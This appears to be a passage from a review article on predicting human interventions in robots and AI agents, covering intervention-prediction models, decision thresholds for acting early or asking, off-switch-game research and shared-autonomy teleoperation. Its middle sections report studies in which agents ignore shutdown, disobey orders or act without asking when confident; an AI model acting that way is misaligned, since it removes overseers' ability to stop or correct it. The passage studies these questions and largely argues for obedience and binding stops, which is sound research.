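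Every test case ended in a correction, so the model only had to predict when it would come, not whether. The researchers also gave it the true goal. On a real robot, it would predict a time for a correction even during movements that nobody wanted to correct, and someone would have to supply or estimate the goal. To be useful for acting early, it would need to be paired with a model that estimates whether a correction is coming.

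### Applying one correction to the next few moments

People often step in before the most dangerous moment. If a driver steers away from a parked truck ten meters ahead, a car that only copies this action learns what to do at ten meters but not at five. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this by applying the correction to positions the car would have reached if nobody had intervened.

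1. The agent proposes an action, such as driving straight on.
2. The software predicts the next ten steps, about one second of driving, assuming the agent keeps repeating that action. It shows the path to the human supervisor.
3. If the path looks dangerous, the supervisor takes over and steers left.
4. For the current position and several predicted ones, the software records that steering left is better than driving straight on.
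5. The agent learns from these comparisons as well as from the supervisor's actual driving.

The horizon, L, is the number of predicted steps that receive the correction. If L is too short, the training data won't include the positions closest to the truck. If it is too long, the car may learn to keep steering left after it has passed the truck, which could take it off the road.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound that describes this trade-off. Under certain assumptions, the gap in performance between the human and the agent grows no faster than a constant times:

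√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The symbol ε measures how imperfectly the agent has learned the recorded comparisons. δ_pref measures how much those comparisons differ from what the person would have chosen in the predicted positions. δ_dist measures how much the positions in the training data differ from those the agent meets when it drives alone. A longer horizon L reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. The bound doesn't give the best value of L, so the researchers searched for it by trial and error. In the driving simulator, success rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps (about 0.4 seconds) and eventually fell at longer horizons.

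With human supervisors, the agent completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, of which a person controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46%, with a person in control for 4,900 steps. Human drivers completed 95%. In tests with a simulated supervisor, predicting the car's path with a crude model that treated all other traffic as stationary worked nearly as well as a full simulation, with success rates of 78% and 81%.

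The method teaches the agent what the supervisor would probably want a moment later, so that the supervisor has fewer reasons to intervene in the future. It doesn't estimate whether they will intervene. It assumes that the supervisor's correction is right, so with poor corrections like those in the *Q-OIL* experiment, the software would copy each mistake to several positions. All the driving and robot tests took place in simulation, and only five students took part.

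### Four ways of supervising a web agent

Unlike a robot arm's work, a web agent's work divides into clear steps, such as a click or a typed word. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* introduces CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 sessions in which 20 people each did 20 tasks with a web agent. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. Participants could pause the agent or take over at any time.

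People intervened to correct mistakes, break the agent out of loops, and deal with drop-down menus and other page elements it couldn't handle. They also intervened because of preferences they hadn't stated. For example, some people asked the agent to buy toothpaste and only thought to mention the brand once they saw what it was choosing.

The researchers grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they stepped in and whether they gave control back:

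- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often, usually late in the task, and sometimes gave control back.
- Collaborative users made short interventions earlier in the task and consistently gave control back.
- Takeover users seldom intervened, but when they did, they tended to finish the task themselves.

If an agent clicks the wrong filter early on, a collaborative user might fix it at once, while a takeover user does nothing until near the end. An agent that predicts an intervention should expect to continue working afterward if the user is collaborative, but may be about to lose control of the task if the user is a takeover user.

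Before each of the agent's actions, the models predicted whether the user would intervene. They received the session so far, a screenshot, a text description of the page and the agent's proposed action.

The researchers took two open-weight language models and trained them further on 1,247 steps from the dataset. They then tested both on another 251 steps, alongside general-purpose commercial models from 2024 and 2025. These tests did not include hands-off users because they had no interventions to predict. The researchers later put versions of the smaller model into a live agent.

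### High accuracy and 29 missed interventions

Users intervened at about 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that always predicted no intervention would have an accuracy of 0.853. The best fine-tuned model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, had the same accuracy.

F1 is a better measure for rare events. It combines precision and recall, and it is 0 for a program that never predicts an intervention:

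F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The fine-tuned Gemma had a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.216, so its F1 was 0.302. The counts below are reconstructed from the published scores, which don't include them.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0.853 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts an intervention | 0.147 | 37 | 0 | 214 | 0.257 |
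| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.853 | 8 | 29 | 8 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 0.641 | 21 | 16 | 74 | 0.318 |

The fine-tuned model correctly predicted eight interventions and raised eight false alarms, so it was exactly as accurate as if it had never predicted an intervention. Gemini's accuracy was much lower, but it correctly predicted more than half of the interventions and had a slightly higher F1. Which model is more useful depends on whether a missed intervention does more harm than a false alarm.

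*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* also reports that fine-tuning improved prediction accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%, measured in percentage points over the same models without fine-tuning. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.239 to 0.853. Before fine-tuning, it predicted an intervention at nearly every step, so a program that never predicted one would have shown the same improvement over the untuned model.

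The test also included only 37 interventions, so catching eight of them is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 11% to 37%, even if the steps were independent.

The same model would be less precise with users who intervene less often. It raised false alarms at 8 of the 214 steps without an intervention, or 3.7%. Suppose another group of users intervenes at 20 of every 1,000 steps, and the model's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. It would catch about four of those 20 interventions and raise about 37 false alarms. Precision would fall from 50% to about 11%, and every alarm would be false for a user who never intervenes.

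### New users, new tasks and agents that change

The CowCorpus data was split by session, not by person, so the model could train on some of a user's sessions and be tested on others. Its scores therefore don't show how well it would do with a new user. Models trained for a particular style generally did best with users of that style. The exception was the takeover group, for which the hands-on model worked better, probably because takeover users provided only 11 interventions. Knowing a new user's style might therefore help, but there would be no history from which to determine it.

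Better evidence comes from robot arms. When Wang and Fitzgerald tested their models on people whose corrections weren't in the training data, the steady-decline forecasts didn't get significantly worse. But these people supervised the same arm on the same task, and differences in experience could matter more elsewhere. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, an experienced participant took over because the robot was exploring inefficiently. Some novices at first waited for clearer signs of trouble but later began taking over for the same reason, so a model fitted to someone's first session could soon be out of date.

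A model's settings may also not carry over to new tasks. In MILE, the effort c was 60 and σ was 75 for opening a drawer, while c was 150 and σ was 200 for pressing a button. The numbers differ partly because action probabilities have different scales in different tasks, so someone would need to adjust them for each new task. Teegavarapu and colleagues used one setting for all their participants and tasks, which is encouraging, but all three tasks involved a simulated arm handling objects. In CowCorpus, everyone did the same ten standard tasks, so the model may have trained on one person's search for a flight and then been tested on another person's search for the same flight.

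A model can also fail because the agent has improved. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that would place either 25% or 75% of the shapes correctly if left alone. People tolerated less deviation from the better robot when its movements were direct or made its goal clear, although the researchers had expected people to trust it more and correct it later. People also gave the better robot more unnecessary corrections, and more often failed to correct the worse one when it needed help.

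MILE can represent some changes of this kind, because its mental model can adjust to an operator who now expects better actions. It would then predict fewer interventions, all else being equal. But the 60-person experiment suggests that people may also become less tolerant as a robot improves, which would lead to more interventions. A model trained on the weaker robot could therefore mispredict interventions on the better one, even if it correctly estimated how much the operator's expectations had risen.

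Acting on the predictions changes the data as well. Suppose the kitchen arm starts to slow down whenever its software predicts that the operator will press the stop button near a glass jar, so the operator stops pressing it. If the software then trains on the new recordings, which show many glass jars and hardly any presses, it may stop predicting presses near glass. The arm would then speed up again, and the operator would have to go back to pressing the button. To avoid this, the designer could record each early slowdown separately, so that the software doesn't treat the lack of a press as evidence that the operator would have accepted full speed.

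## Acting early, asking or waiting

How the machine should respond to a predicted intervention depends on how likely the intervention is, the harm each response would do if the prediction is wrong, and the benefit it would bring if the prediction is right. If the kitchen arm's software calculates a 10% chance that the operator is about to press the stop button, it may be sensible for the arm to slow down but not to hand over the joystick.

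### When an early accommodation is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the operator will intervene. If the arm accommodates an intervention that was never coming, it wastes c, such as a few seconds of work. If the intervention was coming, accommodating early avoids a loss L, such as a jar that breaks because the operator pressed the button too late. Accommodating is better than carrying on when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which gives a threshold:

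p > c ÷ (c + L)

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the use of this kind of threshold in LookOut, an experimental Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. In terms of these values, c is how much worse acting is than not acting when the user doesn't want help, and L is how much better acting is when the user does.

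Each action has its own threshold. Suppose L is 20. If a needless slowdown causes a loss of 1, the arm should slow down when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If needlessly handing over control causes a loss of 10, because the operator has to stop other work and steer, the arm should hand over control only when p is above 10/30, or about 33%. When p is 10%, the arm should slow down but keep control.

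Even weak predictors can be good enough for actions that do little harm when the prediction is wrong. About 11% of the alarms from the web-agent model in the previous section would be right with users who rarely intervene, and the model based on a robot's recent progress was right 17.5% of the time. With these penalties for mistakes, either model would justify slowing down but not giving up control.

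A low threshold also means that most accommodations are needless. If the arm slows whenever p reaches 5%, about 19 of every 20 slowdowns at that level will be unnecessary. An operator who doesn't mind one slowdown may be annoyed by many, so a designer who measures c from a single slowdown will probably set the threshold too low.

The formula also assumes that slowing down addresses the operator's reason for stepping in. If it does so in only half of the cases where the operator would have intervened, the threshold doubles to about 10%. Because p is low when the operator has stopped watching, the arm should also slow down whenever its separate estimate of danger is high enough.

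### What the operator's actual choice is worth

An agent can act on a prediction instead of finding out what the operator would really do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot should find out. The robot is considering an action and trying to benefit the operator, but doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the operator either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

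Waiting here means holding the action back until the operator has chosen. An arm that keeps moving toward the jar and relies on the operator to press the button in time is not waiting in this sense.

Suppose an action is worth U to the operator and switching off is worth 0. Acting without waiting is then worth the average of U. If the operator always chooses correctly, they let good actions through and stop bad ones, so waiting is worth the average of the greater of U and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, as long as the delay itself does no harm. It is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

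Suppose a software agent is about to buy a non-refundable train ticket. There is a 70% chance that the user wants it, in which case buying it is worth 10. Otherwise, buying it is worth −20.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Buys regardless | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Waits for a reliable user | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Obeys a predictor that is right 90% of the time in each case | 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 | 5.7 |

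Acting on the prediction is far better than buying regardless, but following the user's real choice is worth 1.3 more. Acting on the prediction is therefore better than waiting for that choice only if the delay reduces the value by more than 1.3.

The predictors that researchers have tested on real interventions are less accurate than the 90 percent assumed above. With the error rates of either the fine-tuned web-agent model or Gemini 2.5 Pro, obeying the predictor would be worth about 2.0 in the ticket example. With the web-agent model, waiting would be better unless the delay reduced the outcome's value by more than about 5.

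### Slow operators

Waiting usually reduces the value of the outcome. If each second of delay reduces it by 0.5 in the ticket example, the agent should wait for a reliable user who answers within 2.6 seconds, but should obey the 90% predictor if the user is slower. People in the *Mirror Eyes* experiment took about five seconds to tell the robot to stop. A delay that long would reduce the value by about 2.5, so the agent should obey the predictor.

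How much an agent loses by waiting can also depend on other agents. An agent that pauses to check with its user may lose the last seat on the train to one that doesn't. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study whether agents that would each allow human oversight on their own still allow it when they interact.

### Mistaken operators and the debate on obedience

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. For less extreme cases, they model an operator who makes more mistakes when little is at stake:

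probability of letting the action go ahead = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how unreliable the operator is, from 0 for someone who always chooses correctly to infinity for someone who chooses at random. In the ticket example, a user with a β of 5 would wrongly stop 12% of good purchases and let through 2% of bad ones, and waiting for the user's decision would be worth 6.1. With a β of 20, waiting would be worth 2.7, still better than buying regardless. The agent would do better to ignore the user only if the user's choices were close to random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of mistakes and proves, in its main theorem, that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

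A predictor trained on an operator's choices also learns the operator's mistakes, so those mistakes don't necessarily make prediction more attractive. If the user is wrong 10% of the time in each case, waiting for them is worth 5.7. If a predictor matches this user's choices 90% of the time, with independent errors, it makes the right purchase decision only 82% of the time, and acting on its predictions is worth about 4.7. To do better than the user, the agent would have to predict what is good for them rather than what they will do.

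A confident agent has much less reason to wait. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and waiting for a reliable answer is worth 40.5. But the user could mishear the question or say yes to be polite, and if their answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

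This reasoning is sound if the agent's confidence is justified, but it can go badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the ticket agent puts the chance that its user wants the ticket at 99% when it is really 70%. It would calculate that buying regardless is worth 9.7 and that waiting for a user who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 8.9. It would therefore buy the ticket, although the true expected value of buying is 1 and that of waiting is 5.7. Carey (2017) similarly argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in a system's model of what people value can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

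In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether a robot should follow an order it has already received. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses past orders to estimate what the operator wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate. They prove that if the robot's model is right and the operator sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot of the second kind outperforms the obedient one by sometimes disobeying. The worse the orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the operator wants.

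The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the operator cares about. Suppose the kitchen arm's model includes only the operator's preferences about speed and the jar's safety. The operator tells the arm to stop because its motor is waking a baby in the next room. No preference about speed or jars explains this order, so the arm treats it as a mistake and keeps going. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

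Milli and colleagues therefore propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first several orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether each order, taken alone, fits its model. If orders often don't fit, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this improved results when the model was missing features and did no lasting harm when it wasn't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

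An agent that acts before an intervention has even less information, because it hasn't received the order. The case for obedience is also stronger for stops than for other corrections, because telling a robot to stop takes much less skill than steering it, which people in the *Q-OIL* experiment often did badly. A designer can have the arm use its estimates to decide when to slow down early, and still make the stop button work regardless of those estimates. Neth notes that an agent that only listens to its user can still ignore the answer, whereas in the off-switch game the answer is binding.

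### Flip-Team and the chance that someone steps in

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, a framework for deciding who should have control that takes into account how likely the operator is to step in. It covers systems in which either the human or the machine is in control at any moment, without blending their commands. Each switch carries a penalty *h* for the human, because it takes attention and effort, and a penalty *a* for the machine if it helps arrange the handover.

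The override propensity, p, is the probability that the human actually takes over when doing so would be worthwhile and the machine hasn't requested it. An alert operator has a high propensity, and a tired or very trusting one has a low propensity. If D is how much future costs would fall with the human in control, there are three options:

- The machine keeps control, which saves nothing and costs nothing.
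- The machine leaves it to the human to override, which saves p × D on average and costs h.
- Both agree to a handover, which saves D and costs h + a.

Relying on an override beats keeping control when D is above h/p, and beats an agreed handover when D is below a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if the override propensity is high enough:

p ≥ h ÷ (h + a)

In the test, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, so the threshold was 0.6. If p is 0.7, the machine should rely on an override when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and arrange a handover when D is higher. If p is 0.3, relying on an override is never best, and an agreed handover is worthwhile once D exceeds 0.5.

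This formula looks like c/(c + L), but it compares two downsides of switching control and leaves out the harm from not switching. A high override propensity therefore means only that, if the human should take over, the machine may be able to let them initiate the switch.

Banik and Hovakimyan also propose estimating the propensity while the system runs. Over repeated sessions, the software can divide the number of overrides at a given step by the number of times the machine was in control there without requesting a handover. Within a session, it can update the estimate after every step:

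new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the human overrode, 0 if not)

With λ at 0.9 and an old estimate of 0.30, an override raises the estimate to 0.37, and a step without one lowers it to 0.27. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the suggested response is to alert the operator.

However, people also don't override when the machine is doing well. The web-agent users in the previous section intervened at about 15% of steps, so this method would estimate their propensity at about 0.15 and might keep alerting users who were paying full attention. To measure propensity properly, the software would have to count only the moments when an override was worthwhile, and it would need some other way to identify those moments.

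The test used a simulated drone and a simulated human. The drone had to descend to a target height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The human was a controller that corrected errors faster than the autopilot but at a higher cost. Its override propensity was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end, and Flip-Team was given these values in advance. The costs below are averages over 1,000 runs.

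| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the autopilot always in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match these results.

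Switching on error alone was worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but this strategy switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so poor timing seems a likelier cause. They didn't test a strategy that considered switching costs but ignored the override propensity, so it is unclear how much predicting the human's behavior helped. Each run lasted only three seconds, which is too short for most real operators to usefully take control and give it back. The test shows that the calculation can work when its assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about real operators.

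### Asking as the middle option

LookOut opened the calendar for an email that might be about a meeting when it estimated a high probability that the user wanted this, asked the user when the probability was moderate, and did nothing when it was low. Asking avoids both needless accommodations and missed ones, but it takes the operator's attention every time.

Let k be the cost of a question, and suppose the operator answers correctly and in time. Asking is better than carrying on when p is above k/L, and better than accommodating when p is below 1 − k/c. With L at 20, the best response depends on the other costs as follows:

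| Possible accommodation | Cost of asking (k) | Carry on | Ask | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down (c = 1) | 1 | Below 5% | Never | Above 5% |
| Give up control (c = 10) | 1 | Below 5% | 5% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Give up control (c = 10) | 4 | Below 20% | 20% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Give up control (c = 10) | 7 | Below 33% | Never | Above 33% |

The arm should never ask whether to slow down, because asking carries as large a penalty as a needless slowdown. Giving up control carries a much larger penalty, so asking first is worthwhile at almost any probability of intervention if the penalty for asking is small. When that penalty is 1, asking is worthwhile at probabilities from 5% to 90%, but the range shrinks to 10%–45% if half of the answers come too late and the arm carries on without them.

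Questions also become more of a burden as they accumulate. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks for permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted but would be practically useless. Asking about a whole plan takes fewer questions, but people are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step.

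The answers available to the operator also matter. In another of Freedman and Gleave's examples, a robot has 100 rounds to help, and its first proposal is bad. If the operator can only approve the proposal or shut the robot down, a robot that expects to find a better action has a reason to ignore the shutdown. Adding the answer "wait" lets the operator reject the proposal while leaving the robot on.

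Asking may not help if the operator lacks information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code is for. Only the user knows which version the computer runs. If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without naming the version, the expected value is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the expected value rises to 1.75, because the older code does little harm on the wrong system. But if the assistant names the version each time, the user can always make the right choice, and the expected value is 2 before accounting for the burden of asking.

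*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which a robot doesn't ask because the operator wouldn't act on the question. A warehouse robot detects a broken shelf bracket and knows that its planned grasp will probably topple the stack. The operator can't see the damage and puts the chance of a problem at 30%. They value a safe grasp at 430 and a dangerous one at −840, so they would stop the robot only if they thought the chance was above 430/1,270, or 34%. They would let it go ahead even if it asked, so it goes ahead without asking. If they understood that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, they would stop it, and asking would be worthwhile. The robot could also tell them about the problem in the question itself, by asking "The bracket is broken. Should I stop?"

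*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking the question whose answer would most improve the decision, and only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption of interrupting. That question isn't always about whatever the agent is least sure of. For example, an agent booking a flight may have no idea whether its user prefers a window seat, but it shouldn't ask if only aisle seats are left.

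### Reversibility and time

The value of the user's answer depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. In the ticket example, an unwanted purchase counts as a loss of 20. The loss might be only 2 if the user could cancel for a small fee, or 200 if the purchase ruined an important trip.

| Cost of an unwanted purchase | Buy regardless | Obey the 90% predictor | Wait for a reliable user | Most that waiting should cost |
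|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 5.7 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 200 | −53 | 0.3 | 7 | 6.7 |

If the ticket is easy to cancel, the agent should usually buy it, and obeying the predictor would be slightly worse than ignoring it. If a mistake would be very expensive, even a predictor that is right 90% of the time adds almost nothing, and the agent should ask unless getting an answer would use up nearly all the benefit of the purchase. The agent also has to ask before it commits itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that passing a decision to someone else is most valuable at that point and becomes less valuable as side effects accumulate.

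An answer is useless if it arrives after the jar has fallen. Giving up control also helps only if the operator has time to take over safely. When time is short, the arm can first do something minor and reversible, such as slowing down at a 5% probability of intervention, which gives it time to ask about going around the jar. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to choose the day.

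The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. LookOut withdrew its offer after a while, and waited longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help. That was reasonable because the user could still open the calendar by hand. Mutlu's *AI as Design Material* describes the opposite default in the Apple Watch, which asks whether the wearer is OK after an apparent fall and calls emergency services after 60 seconds without an answer. Silence is a reason to act here because a person who has been knocked unconscious can't answer.

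## Robot arms and teleoperation that act on predicted intent

A joystick moves in two or three directions, while a robot arm's hand can move in three and turn about three axes. An operator who steers the arm directly may have to keep switching the joystick between modes, which is tedious. If software can work out what the operator is reaching for, it can supply some of the movement. The two then steer together, and an operator who disagrees can push the joystick the other way instead of pressing a stop button.

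### Inferring the goal

Suppose a glass jar stands 40 cm ahead of the robot's gripper and 30 cm to the left, and a mug stands 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. The operator wants one of them but hasn't said which. The software can start by giving each a probability of 50%, then use Bayes' rule to update after every movement of the joystick:

P(goal | commands so far) ∝ P(commands so far | goal) × P(goal)

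If people who want the jar push left 60% of the time, and people who want the mug push left 20% of the time, one push to the left raises the probability that the person wants the jar to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. A second push to the left raises it to 90%.

These percentages come from a model of how people steer. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, assume that people mostly steer efficiently, so the probability of a series of commands falls exponentially as its inefficiency rises. In their experiment, they measured inefficiency roughly as the time needed to reach the object. They calculate the probabilities from the operator's commands alone. If they included the arm's own contribution, any drift toward the jar based on a weak guess would count as further evidence for the jar.

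The model also assumes that people steer as if nobody were helping them, which often isn't true. If the arm drifts left and the operator pushes right only to straighten its path, the software counts that push as evidence that the operator wants the mug.

### Blending the two commands

In policy blending, the software picks the most likely goal, calculates its own command for reaching it, and takes a weighted average of that command and the operator's. The weight on the software's command is α, as in the formula for shared autonomy in the first section.

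Dragan and Srinivasa showed in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) that earlier assistance methods fit this formula. For example, α switches from 0 to 1 in a method that takes over completely once it is confident in its prediction.

A simple choice for α is the gap between the two probabilities. After one push to the left, the gap is 75% − 25%, so α is 0.5. Suppose the operator now pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second. The software would move the arm directly toward the jar at the same speed, which is 6 cm per second to the left and 8 ahead. The arm moves at the average of the two commands, 3 cm per second to the left and 9 ahead. After a second push to the left, α rises to 0.8 and the operator's command has a weight of only 0.2.

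In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude from a user study that α should depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who that user is, as well as on confidence in the goal.

### Helping before one goal is certain

With α set this way, the arm gives no help while the jar and the mug are equally likely, although moving straight ahead would bring the gripper closer to both. Hindsight optimization, the method that Javdani and colleagues proposed, takes advantage of such moves. The software pretends that it will learn the true goal right after its next move. It calculates what each move would cost for each goal, including the best way to continue from there, and averages the results:

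expected cost of a move = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of the move for that goal

Moving 1 cm straight ahead brings the gripper about 0.8 cm closer to both objects. Moving 1 cm toward the jar brings it 1 cm closer to the jar but only 0.28 cm closer to the mug, an average of 0.64 cm when the two are equally likely. The arm should therefore start straight ahead, then turn gradually toward the jar as evidence for the jar builds up. The directions below are chosen to minimize the remaining distance, ignoring the arm's movement between pushes.

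| Pushes to the left | Probability of the jar | α in policy blending | Best direction in hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | Straight ahead |
| 1 | 75% | 0.5 | 21° to the left |
| 2 | 90% | 0.8 | 31° to the left |

The jar itself is 37° to the left. If the gripper were directly between the two objects, moving closer to one would take it further from the other, so the arm would wait for evidence of which one the operator wanted. The full method adds a penalty for departing from the operator's command. Because the software assumes that the goal is about to become clear, it never moves the arm just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues think people would find such moves frustrating.

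In a study, ten people with experience in robotics each used both hindsight optimization and policy blending to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm and two joysticks. Hindsight optimization was significantly faster and needed significantly less joystick input. Two grasps failed with each method, and participants repeated them.

Participants noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimization, but they felt more in control with blending. On a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, their average preference was 2.9. With so few participants, the difference from neutral wasn't statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. People who preferred hindsight optimization sometimes let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it toward the right object, while those who preferred blending often resisted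 its movements.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of considering several goals. The blending version based α on the distance to the nearest object and gave no help at the starting position, whereas hindsight optimization helped from the start. Helping earlier may account for some of the time saved.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Today's systems grew out of these two methods, which both need a list of possible goals. Several newer systems don't need that list in advance. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents VOSA, which makes its own list using a depth camera on the robot's wrist. A vision model counts the objects on the table, a clustering algorithm locates each one, and the list changes as people add or remove things. VOSA then predicts and blends in the older way, but α never exceeds 0.8, so the operator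 always has some influence. In the experiments, VOSA still had to be told where objects could be put down.

*SAPS* (2026) takes the machine's command from a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It compares three ways of combining this command with the operator's: a complete takeover, an equal blend, and a blend whose weighting depends on how closely the directions of the two commands match.

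*BlenDAgger* (2026) does not assume a set of goals. A learned policy moves the arm until the person chooses to intervene. The software then blends the person's command with its own, carries out the result and uses it for further training. Unless α, the weight on the software's command, drops to 0, the intervention only partly overrides the policy, because part of the movement the person objected to remains in the command and the training data.

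Other systems learn to infer intentions directly from gaze, muscle signals or movement. Farhadi and colleagues write that these systems can be very accurate with enough training data, but struggle with intentions missing from that data.

### Fighting the robot

A wrong guess can be worse than no help, because the operator has to cancel the software's command as well as steer the arm. Suppose α is 0.5 and the software is steering toward the jar, but the operator wants the mug. To move the arm straight to the mug, the operator has to push hard to the right and slightly backward, and the arm then moves at only 2.8 cm per second. If α were above 0.5 and both commands had the same top speed, the operator couldn't even hold the arm still.

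Pushing to the right would usually soon raise the software's estimate that the person wants the mug, and the arm would change direction. This may not happen if the mug isn't on the software's list of goals. Belsare and colleagues deliberately created this problem in one of three tasks by placing the target behind two other objects and including only those two on the preset list. Eighteen people did each task with the joystick alone, with blending based on a preset list, and with VOSA.

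Both assisted modes used the same measure of confidence in a goal:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the operator's command + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

For a full push of the joystick, agreement ranges from −1 (directly away from an object) to 1 (straight toward it). If the gripper is touching an object and the operator pushes fully away from it, the confidence for that object is still 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The confidence for a very distant object is little more than 0.3, even when the operator pushes straight toward it. An operator trying to reach past the front two objects could therefore push hard while the software still predicted that they wanted one of those two.

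People took longer and used more input with the preset list than with VOSA, and they did worse with it than with the joystick alone. The arm alternated between the two objects on the list, and one participant thought the task was impossible. Most people preferred VOSA, 38% preferred the joystick, and nobody preferred the preset list.

In another task, participants put drinks on a shelf while someone else kept unloading more onto the table, so the preset list became outdated. Participants were much faster with either form of assistance than with the joystick alone. The ratings below are averages on a seven-point scale.

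| Task and mode | In control | Helpful | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target, joystick only | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Hidden target, preset list | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Hidden target, VOSA | 4.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Shelving, joystick only | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Shelving, preset list | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Shelving, VOSA | 4.6 | 6.1 | 2.1 |

People felt most in control with the joystick alone in both tasks, although Belsare and colleagues don't mark these differences as statistically significant. In the shelving task, most people still preferred VOSA, so they seem to have accepted feeling less in control to get useful help.

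The third task was simple, and the preset list was correct for it. VOSA was faster than the joystick alone and came within about eight seconds of the preset list, but participants were almost evenly split over which of the three modes they preferred. Three participants preferred the joystick in every task. The whole study had only six failures, such as knocking over an object. Three happened with the preset list, two with the joystick and one with VOSA, which is too few to tell which mode is safest.

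A designer could reduce this kind of fighting by adding "none of these" to the list of goals and giving the operator full control when that option becomes the most likely explanation of their commands.

### Less control even when the robot is right

Better predictions would prevent many of these conflicts, but they may not give people a sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions are causing what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied this in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, using an arm that was given the target from the start and so never guessed wrong.

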